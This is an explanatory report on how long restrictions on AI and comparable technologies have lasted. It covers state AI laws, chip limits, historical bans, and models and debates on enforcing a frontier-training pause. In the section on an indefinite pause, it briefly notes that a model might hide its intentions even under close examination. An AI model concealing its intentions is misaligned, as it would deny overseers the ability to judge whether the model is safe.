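Presidents could quickly tighten or loosen the limit, but neither Biden nor Trump abolished it in any of these changes. Fear of falling behind another country helps explain why. According to Cooper and colleagues, the Trump administration opposed state AI laws partly because it thought they could make the United States lose the AI race. The same fear is a reason to keep the best chips from China. A restriction that burdens a rival has supporters that a restriction on domestic companies lacks, though Nvidia lost sales and so had a strong reason to lobby for exceptions.

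### Restrictions that held

The argument about the AI race doesn't always persuade lawmakers. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years through a large tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted with the majority after a compromise failed. But supporters plainly didn't have the votes to keep the ban.

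Opponents of state laws then turned to the executive branch and the courts. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws, and four months later it joined xAI's case. Even after Colorado repealed its original law, a federal proposal in July 2026 singled it out, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Lawsuits don't always delay these laws either. In September 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a Minnesota law while the company's lawsuit continued, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The law allows fines for companies whose AI lets users create nude images of real people. It addresses a specific harm with obvious victims, whereas Colorado's law required companies to look for discrimination that might not exist.

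In the same session that they narrowed the AI Act, Colorado's legislators also passed a chatbot safety law that requires operators to estimate users' ages and protect teenagers from sexual content and emotional dependence, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. As with New York's school moratorium, concern about children attracted support for AI restrictions while other rules were being loosened.

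### Who has to agree

The legal form of a restriction determines who can undo it.

| Legal form | Example | Who had to agree to the change | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | High-risk AI rules | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months after the proposal |
| State statute | Colorado's AI Act | Both chambers and the governor | 13 days after the final bill's introduction |
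| Agency rule | Worldwide chip limits | The Commerce Department, under the president | Four months after the rule was issued |
| Executive order | Biden's AI order | The president | The next president's first day |
| Regulator's order | Italy's order against ChatGPT | The Garante's four-member board | 29 days after the order |

A statute is hardest to delay or rewrite when the people who must agree to the change are divided. Titone could block a delay in May 2025 because Colorado's legislators had not settled on an alternative and were running out of time. Once they had settled on one, the need for three approvals hardly slowed them. The EU's delay also met little opposition by the end. Parliament's two lead committees backed it by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

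Executive restrictions depend much more on who holds office. The Commerce Department needed no vote in Congress to impose its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models or to lift it 18 days later. A federal statute limiting frontier AI would be harder to pass and harder to reverse, since both would normally need the House, the Senate and the president.

Suspending a law's enforcement takes fewer people than repealing it. Replacing Colorado's AI Act required the votes of at least 51 legislators (a majority in each chamber) and the governor's signature. An agreement between xAI and the attorney general, approved by one magistrate judge, had already suspended enforcement.

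## How long restrictions on other technologies have lasted

No restriction on generative AI is much more than four years old, so it is too early to tell whether one would last for decades. Some restrictions on other technologies are old enough to provide evidence. The cases below were not randomly sampled and are all well known, so they can suggest why some restrictions outlast others but not how long a typical one lasts.

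| Restriction | In force | Legal form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to some recombinant-DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Voluntary agreement among scientists | Gave way to safety guidelines |
| US funding pause on gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | Executive decision | Gave way to case-by-case review, but a new suspension began in 2025 |
| EU moratorium on new genetically modified crops | About October 1998 to May 2004 | None, as approvals simply stopped | Gave way to strict approval rules |
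| New Orleans's ban on police facial recognition | December 2020 to July 2022 | City ordinance | Relaxed for violent crimes |
| California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras | January 2020 to January 2023 | State statute with an end date | Expired |
| Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition | Since June 2020 | Company policy | Planned for one year, extended indefinitely in 2021 |
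| New York City's school phone ban | Strictly enforced from 2006 to March 2015 | School system regulation | Lifted, but a state law brought in a new ban in 2025 |
| Britain's ban on human reproductive cloning | Since December 2001 | Statute | Still in force |

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA technology joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She dropped the experiment after another biologist warned that the altered bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Two years later, other researchers gave *E. coli* new genes for antibiotic resistance, and more scientists began to worry.

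In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, Mertz's supervisor, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, according to *Trust in Science*. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

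The letter called for the halt to last only until an international conference could assess the hazards. That conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Participants decided, over some objections, that the work should continue under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The guidelines matched each experiment to a level of containment. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

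Legislators proposed controls during the 1970s, but none became law. The NIH could still partly enforce its guidelines, because it funded most of the research and could withdraw the money.

The rules then loosened as evidence accumulated. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that most of this work was no longer regulated. Berg and Singer had both organised the Asilomar conference, so they had a reason to present it as a success, but the safety record supports them.

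The halt ended before it faced much commercial pressure. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules while racing to clone the insulin gene, according to Yi. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Universal compliance for seven months is therefore weak evidence that scientists would have kept to a halt of several years.

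### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other pathogen so that it becomes more harmful, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. They hope to learn how dangerous strains might evolve, but an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause lasted 38 months. It ended the day the health department issued a framework for reviewing risky projects one at a time, according to the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some scientists were relieved and planned to resume their experiments.

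The restriction returned in a stronger form after the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They missed the deadline, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that September. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

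The suspension had no end date, so the missed deadline prolonged it. Even under the new policy, it stays in place until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up a review system. Delay had the opposite result for Colorado's AI Act because it postponed the act's start, and the act never took effect.

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for research it defines as "dangerous". A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose access to federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the definition is too broad and will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

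The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all of it would require a statute. A similar limit on AI would accomplish little, since private companies pay for most frontier training.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

EU approvals of genetically modified crops stopped in 1998 because several national governments would not support more until the EU had stricter rules. The EU never passed a law declaring this moratorium, and Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision to wait for those rules.

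The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that a moratorium existed, but a WTO (2006) panel found that it had applied one between June 1999 and August 2003, the month the panel was established. The US government dated the moratorium's start to October 1998, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. The panel also found that the EU had broken trade rules in its handling of 24 of the 27 products in dispute, according to the US Trade Representative's summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

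The moratorium had ended by the time of that ruling. On 19 May 2004 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for use as food, the first new approval since mid-1998. Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that national governments had failed to agree on it, which left the decision to the Commission. New EU rules on approving and labelling modified food had started to apply a month earlier, giving some governments the stricter rules they had wanted.

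American industry groups estimated that the EU's moratorium on genetically modified (GM) food cost them about $300 million a year in exports, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. They had a strong motive to fight the moratorium but could not vote in Europe, where shoppers could still buy ordinary food and many distrusted GM food.

Modified crops remained rare in European fields after the moratorium ended. According to a news report reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, a trade campaign network, the EU had approved only a handful for growing, mostly before the moratorium. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban growing approved modified crops on their territory, and most soon did so in all or part of it.

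The EU substantially loosened its rules for some gene-edited plants only in June 2026. Under the new regulation, those equivalent to conventional plants get a simpler route to market, while the others remain under an adapted version of the old rules. Edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the change as a way to get plants that resist pests and a changing climate.

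The moratorium lasted less than six years, but the strict rules that replaced it have lasted more than 20. Counting only the moratorium greatly understates how long Europe has restricted the technology.

### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Governments began to ban human cloning within a year, before anyone had shown it was possible. California passed a five-year moratorium in 1997 and made it permanent in 2002. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001 and kept the ban when it rewrote its fertility law in 2008. Dozens of other countries have similar laws, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

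The laws don't fully explain this. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, and many states have none either, yet no American clinic is known to have cloned a person. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried the same with women would risk many miscarriages and sick children. Infertile couples also have alternatives, such as IVF and donated eggs or sperm, so few people want a clone badly enough to take the risk.

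Restrictions on related research did not last as long. Some scientists wanted to use embryonic stem cells to treat disease, and patients' groups supported them. President George W. Bush limited federal funding for that research in August 2001, and President Barack Obama removed the limit in March 2009. Religious opponents objected to both kinds of work, but only stem-cell research offered treatments that many voters wanted.

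The same disagreement prevented a worldwide treaty. Nearly all governments opposed cloning babies, but some wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

### Police use of facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a database of known faces. It is the closest of these precedents because it is a form of AI, and because police want to use it while civil liberties groups organise against it.

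In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition software. Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed similar bans over the next 16 months. Supporters argued that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces and would let the police track people everywhere. In June 2020, the public learned that Detroit police had wrongly arrested a man named Robert Williams after a false match.

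Some bans on police use of facial recognition were relaxed or expired within three years. New Orleans relaxed its ban after 19 months, when murders were rising, and let police use the software to investigate violent crimes. Virginia barred most local police from using it in July 2021, then allowed them to use it under state rules a year later. California's three-year ban on the software in body cameras expired in January 2023, after a bill to extend it failed.

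San Francisco's ban on facial recognition was still in force in 2024, five years after it passed, but the city's police had sometimes asked other forces to run searches for them. The relaxed rules in New Orleans were no easier to enforce. They allowed police to search only for particular suspects, but for about two years officers received automatic alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by.

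Companies' moratoria have lasted longer than several of the laws. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred the police from using its facial recognition software for a year, to give Congress time to regulate it. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. Microsoft had promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law regulating it, so its restriction also continues.

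Keeping these promises cost Amazon and Microsoft little, because police departments were a tiny part of their business. The promises also had a limited effect on the police, who could buy from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI. A promise not to train frontier models would cost a company much more if building them is its main business. Anthropic's 2026 decision to weaken its promise to pause is therefore better evidence about such commitments than Amazon's moratorium.

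### Phones in New York's schools

New York City had long forbidden students to bring mobile phones to school, and it began to enforce the rule strictly in 2006. Parents complained that they couldn't reach their children while the children were traveling to and from school. Students at schools with metal detectors often paid a dollar a day to leave their phones in a van outside, while students elsewhere could hide a phone in a bag. Mayor Bill de Blasio lifted the ban in March 2015.

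Ten years later, New York State banned students from using phones during the school day, starting in September 2025. By then parents and teachers were worried about social media and distraction, and the governor, Kathy Hochul, had campaigned for a ban. The new law lets students bring their phones, requires schools to give parents another way to contact their children, and doesn't let schools suspend a student just for using a phone. It therefore avoids the main problems that made the old ban unpopular.

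The ban returned as a state law that only the legislature can repeal, whereas a mayor who controlled the schools could undo the earlier rule. The city's 2026 AI restrictions still depend on the school system's own authority.

### What close referendums show

*How long do policy changes matter* summarises a more systematic study of persistence, in which the economist Zach Freitas-Groff followed more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900.

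Freitas-Groff looked only at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually 50%. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because the ones that passed were usually more popular. They might have become law later even if they had lost the first vote, and their popularity would also have protected them from repeal. A proposal that got 50.5% of the vote is probably very similar to one that got 49.5%, and bad weather on election day might have reversed either result. If many more of the narrow winners are in force decades later, passing is probably the reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

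Right after the vote, all the winning proposals were law and none of the losing ones were, a gap of 100 percentage points. After 100 years, just under 80% of the winners were in force, while just under 40% of the losers had passed at a later attempt and were in force. The gap had shrunk to about 40 points, or about 40% of the original effect. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect takes about 50 years to fall by half.

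Most of that decline came from proposals that failed at first and passed later, and about a third came from the repeal of proposals that had passed. The 80% figure is the relevant one for estimating how long a law will last once it has passed. The 40-point gap measures how much difference a narrow victory makes in the long run.

Freitas-Groff thinks these laws last because people stop paying attention. A referendum takes place when interest in the subject is unusually high, and afterwards politicians and campaigners move on, so nobody repeals the law even if voters no longer want it. He found no evidence that people came to like a policy because it had passed. His ratings of each policy's importance did not predict how long its effect persisted, so the laws that lasted were not just trivial ones.

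However, losing campaigners sometimes try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method to study votes on land conservation. They found that places where a proposal narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one narrowly passed.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that most bans soon collapse. But there are reasons to expect a strict AI law to be shorter-lived than the average policy in the study. Passing a referendum had a less lasting effect when the policy directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage, and both would be true of a halt to frontier AI. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would also keep following the issue after the vote.

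The study also counts a policy as in force if some version of it remains. By that measure, even Colorado's rewritten AI Act might count as still in force. In Freitas-Groff's smaller set of federal laws, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, so a policy's details may not last as long as the policy itself.

Finally, a law can stay in place after it stops having any effect. Freitas-Groff gives the example of advanced AI changing the world so much that an old policy no longer matters. A limit on computing power could also lose its effect if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computing power.

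### What separates short restrictions from long ones

Commercial demand is the clearest difference between cloning and the restrictions that ended. Very few people want to clone a human being, whereas demand for frontier AI is enormous. The European moratorium shows that a restriction can last for years despite commercial losses if foreigners bear most of the losses. A country without leading AI companies might therefore find it easier to keep foreign models out, but a pause in the United States would hurt some of its most valuable companies.

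Restrictions can begin and last without visible harm. Europe restricted genetically modified crops for decades without evidence that approved crops had made people ill, and governments banned human cloning before anyone had tried it. However, a safe record can end a restriction, as it did for recombinant DNA. Scientists could build that record because the guidelines allowed experiments under containment. A complete halt to training new frontier models would produce much less evidence of this kind, so its supporters and opponents might still disagree about the danger years later. A serious accident would probably strengthen the case for a halt, as the pandemic strengthened the case against gain-of-function research.

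Restrictions also last longer when organised groups defend them and their opponents are weak or far away. European environmental groups campaigned against genetically modified crops for years, while American exporters had little influence over European voters. In New Orleans, by contrast, the police and the mayor wanted the ban relaxed. Parents' groups now support AI restrictions in schools. A pause in frontier training would have supporters too, but developers, their investors and officials who worry about falling behind China would oppose it.

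People tolerate a ban more easily if they have a substitute. Shoppers had ordinary food, and infertile couples had IVF. A pause in AI training would let people keep the models they already use, so they would lose only improvements they had not yet seen. A deployment limit that withdrew an existing model would be harder to accept, unless a similar one was available.

International agreement can make a restriction last, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. The treaty is still in force, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining. An AI treaty could fail in the same way, though frontier training might be easier to inspect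 than biological weapons development, which a state can carry out in ordinary-looking laboratories.

Trade agreements can work against a restriction, as the EU found at the WTO, but they seem less likely to undo an AI pause that applies equally to domestic and foreign developers.

How long a restriction lasts often depends less on its legal form than on what happens when nobody can agree. Europe's moratorium had no legal text, but it lasted almost twice as long as California's statute on body cameras. European crop developers needed approval to sell their products, so political deadlock kept those products off the market until the Commission was willing to decide alone. California's ban ended because legislators could not agree on the new law needed to keep it.

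A divided government could prolong an AI restriction or let it expire, depending on how the law was written. If developers needed a licence for each large training run, deadlock would tend to keep the restriction in place, provided that officials could not be overruled or told to approve every application. A pause with a fixed end date would lapse unless its supporters won a second vote.

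## Forecasts of how long a strict AI restriction would last

No government has yet tried a long halt to frontier training, so forecasters have no direct record of how long one would last. They have to rely on prediction markets, averages from other bans, or arguments about how rival countries, regulators and voters would behave.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have covered whether an AI pause would start but not how long it would last. On 10 October 2026, bets on Polymarket implied a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic announced its training delay a month after that deadline.

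### A calculation from the early bans

A simple way to forecast from the early bans is to assume a constant hazard rate, which means that a ban still in force has the same chance of ending in the next day whether it began last week or three years ago. The estimated rate is the number of bans that ended divided by the total number of days all the bans were in force.

The four best-documented bans that have ended lasted 29, 135, about 548 and about 1,137 days, an average of about 462 days. If a similar ban has the same chance of ending on each day it remains in force (a constant hazard rate), the chance that it lasts at least *t* days is e^(−t/462). The chance that it lasts at least three years, or 1,095 days, is about 9%.

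But this estimate counts only bans that ended, which makes bans look shorter-lived than they are. It leaves out Stack Overflow's rule against AI-written answers, which is about four years old and very probably still in force. Because the rule's end date is unknown, the usual method is to add its 1,460 days to the total without adding an ending. That gives four endings in 3,309 days, or one every 827 days, and raises the chance that a ban lasts three years to about 27%.

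Other choices change the answer just as much:

| Bans included | Average days per ending | Chance of lasting three years |
|---|---|---|
| The four that ended, without Samsung's | 237 | 1% |
| The four that ended | 462 | 9% |
| Those four and Stack Overflow's rule | 827 | 27% |
| Those five and four company blocks in force since April 2023 | 2,167 | 60% |

The four company blocks in the last row are hypothetical. Several large companies did restrict ChatGPT in early 2023, but nobody has reported what happened to those restrictions.

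With only four endings, the standard 95% confidence interval around the 9% runs from below 1% to about 52%. The bans also aren't a random sample, because journalists are more likely to write about a ban when someone lifts it. The calculation treats a regulator's deal with OpenAI, a chancellor's change of mind and a bank's switch to its own software as the same kind of event. The hazard rate probably wasn't constant either. Italy's regulator had set a deadline, for example, while an old rule may survive because people have stopped thinking about it.

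The forecast depends even more on which past cases are used for comparison. At the rate of the four bans, a restriction has about a 55% chance of ending within a year. Just under 80% of the narrowly approved state policies in Freitas-Groff's study were still in force after a century, which implies roughly a 0.2% chance of ending each year. A law against frontier training would have something in common with both groups, and there is no formula for how much weight to give each.

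### The argument that a pause would soon fail

Much of the argument about duration goes back to a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted in September 2023. The participants agreed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised their views in *Pause For Thought* (2023).

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thought a pause would probably backfire. Any country that stayed out, or that joined but kept developing AI in secret, would stand to gain a large economic and military advantage. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for laboratories in those countries, or stay at home and illegally rent computers abroad. As countries outside the pause caught up, participating governments would face growing pressure to lift it. If Belrose is right, a pause can last about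 as long as the leading country's head start.

Belrose also expected trouble when the pause ended, because a ban on training large models wouldn't stop chips from improving. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause. They could then make years of progress in one jump, with little time to find and fix the problems in each new model. People in the debate call this unused capacity a compute overhang. Lifting the pause gradually would make the jump smaller, but a government afraid of losing its lead might not wait.

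David Manheim, another participant, replied that countries have kept some arms treaties and have largely stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He thought most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. The debate persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, but not that it was nearly impossible. Alexander added that governments could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did, so China's likely refusal should not keep them from starting negotiations.

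Belrose's argument is strong against a pause by one country or a few allies. President Trump has opposed slowing down for much the same reason, worrying that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The argument is weaker against a pause that both the United States and China join, provided each can check that the other is complying.

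### How long two rivals could keep an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause AI work between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Either country can secretly resume work during the pause. The other then has to notice and restart its own programme before it is too late.

In the model, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if they race openly, while a country that cheats undetected gets 3.2. If cheating has a 32% chance of detection, its average payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. This is no better than keeping the agreement, so a 32% chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

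At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader in secret, so inspectors would have that long to detect the attempt. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a later attempt would be faster. Two years into the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months, and inspectors would have to work about twice as intensively to have the same chance of detecting the attempt.

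Neither country will pay more for inspections than it gains by avoiding a race. In the main example, adequate inspections cost more than that after 18.9 months. The table shows how this period changes under other assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
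| Both countries do safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 |
| Restarting a paused programme takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The payoffs and the cost of inspections are illustrative, so Gan does not offer these figures as estimates of how long a treaty would last. They are more useful for comparing treaty designs. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the main example allows. Cheaper inspections would help such a pause last. A limit on making new chips would also help, because the follower's growing computing power shortens the time for a response.

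### Finding hidden data centres

Gan's model assumes that countries can raise the chance of detecting violations by spending more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines whether inspectors could find violations at all. It divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to known data centres, and finding undeclared data centres.

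They think the first two are feasible. Inspectors can shut down a known site if all else fails. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them or their most important parts. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Smaller undeclared data centres are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole site fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller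 one, but the test included only four smaller sites.

A pause therefore seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 of these chips, according to the general-audience summary of *Is a pause enforceable?* (Barten and Koopmanschap, 2026). That figure assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Barten and Koopmanschap can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The figure also rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

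The limit on enforcement also limits how long a restriction could last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train when a pause begins. It would take 10,000 after about two years at the slower rate, or after about seven months at the faster rate.

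Governments could gain time by restricting research into more efficient training. Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thinks they would have to do this to restrain AI for more than a few months. One method would be to interview researchers regularly about their work, since few people can do frontier research. This would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

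He also thinks a restriction is easier to maintain if it begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model. After that, inspectors would have to look for copies of the model, which can run on only a few chips, as well as for large data centres. A developer also has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy.

### The argument that a pause would last too long

Belrose expected a pause to collapse, but Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that governments would never lift it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date. This estimate includes restrictions that are eventually lifted.

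This is the chance that governments will impose such restrictions at all, not the chance that a pause, once begun, will last ten years. The chance that strict restrictions last once they exist could therefore be higher. The range is a personal judgement, not a calculation.

Matthew Barnett described three ways it could happen:

- Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
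- They could extend a temporary pause. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to close all its plants.
- They could make the rules so strict that hardly anyone could comply. It is legal to build nuclear plants in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

He thought governments would extend a temporary pause by default, because developers might be unable to prove that a new model was safe. A model might hide its intentions even when researchers examined it closely. He doubted that developers could provide proof in six months, or perhaps even in decades, if the rules required it. People who feared for their jobs might also support an extension.

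The compute overhang gives governments another reason to extend a pause. Belrose saw it as a danger when a pause ended, but officials could anticipate that danger too. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump in AI capabilities would be when it ended, so officials might become more afraid to lift the restriction.

Matthew Barnett raised the main objection to a permanent pause. As training AI gets cheaper, more people can do it, and he thought that stopping them all for more than a few decades would probably take a worldwide police state. Alexander thought the treaty was unlikely to last long enough to lead to one, because he expected people who dislike AI to stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. He also tried an online forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI by 2040. The most drastic limits on computing power he could enter delayed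 the predicted date only to 2070.

But Alexander was not certain. He pointed out that people a century ago would have been surprised by how effectively California now restricts house-building. Matthew Barnett replied that housing rules can work in one place even if other places build freely, but a ban on AI fails if developers can train it somewhere else, such as Switzerland. Manheim was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but didn't believe governments would keep a policy that everyone agreed had become irrelevant.

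### How the design of a pause affects its length

Belrose and Matthew Barnett could both be right, because they were forecasting different things. Belrose's forecast was about a pause that some important countries refused to join. Barnett's covered any regulation strict enough to delay advanced AI for a decade, even if nobody called it a pause.

The proposals that Alexander found in the debate differ mainly in how they would end:

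| Proposal | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Simple pause | After a fixed period, such as six months |
| Surgical pause, begun just before AI becomes dangerous | Just before a rival catches up |
| Regulatory pause | When a regulator is ready to assess new models |
| Total stop | When training becomes too cheap to prevent, perhaps after a few decades |

Manheim favoured a regulatory pause. A new agency, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, would let small models through quickly and examine frontier models for signs of danger. The pause might be short because it would end once the agency was ready. But the agency could still hold back individual models for years, as Europe's approval rules did with genetically modified crops after the moratorium ended.

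A worldwide moratorium differs in a similar way from measures that only slow AI down. It needs the agreement of every country that could train a frontier model, and one defector can ruin it. Safety tests, liability rules and limits on chip sales can work without a treaty, and if one fails the others continue. Together they might delay advanced AI by years.

How long a restriction lasts also depends on the treaty's rules for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified how to tell that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their rules for ending mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early. Proposals for AI can have the same gap. A commentator writing for the National University of Singapore complained that Anthropic's 2026 call for a pause did not answer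 the question, "a pause toward what, exactly?"

Finke recommends a fixed first period. Governments would set up a new organisation at the start, and after that period it would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. Governments could then raise the limit on computing power in steps, which would shrink the jump that Belrose feared. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the other countries would have some time to react.

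Each way of ending the treaty has a weakness. If it expired on a set date, developers could prepare for that date and lobby against renewal. If it ended when experts agreed that AI was safe, governments might reject their judgement or disagree about which risks the experts should consider. Finke's combination reduces these problems, but a country determined to leave could still declare extraordinary circumstances.

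### Public support for slowing AI

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed in September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. In February, a similar share (63%) chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two surveys gave people different options, so comparing them can't show a small change in opinion, but they suggest that this opinion is not a brief reaction to the company pauses of the summer.

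Fewer surveys have asked about a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that in the summer of 2025, 67% of adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% opposed it. Respondents were told that some experts had proposed the idea, but the question did not mention costs or foreign competitors.

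Mentioning China doesn't necessarily change the result. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. But voters could choose "careful" without accepting any particular restriction. A September 2026 poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, so support probably falls as the restriction gets stricter.

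This suggests that measures to slow AI would have wider support than a long halt. People also gave these answers before any national restriction had made them worse off. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so neither has an obvious advantage. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks either party could still gain by persuading the public that it has the right approach.

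### Organised supporters and opponents

The clearest votes so far have been about data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area.

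Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water and pollution, so many might accept a frontier model trained somewhere else. Local votes could make training more expensive in the United States, but they wouldn't slow the growth of computing power in China. The votes suggest that people will organise against AI companies, but they are weaker evidence that people would defend a pause for years.

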